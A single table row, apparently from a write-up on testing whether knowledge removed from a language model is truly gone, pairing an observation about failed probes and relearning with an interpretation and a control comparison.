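| All probes fail; retraining on some facts restores independent ones | The information is still in the weights | The same retraining works on a model that never had the facts |
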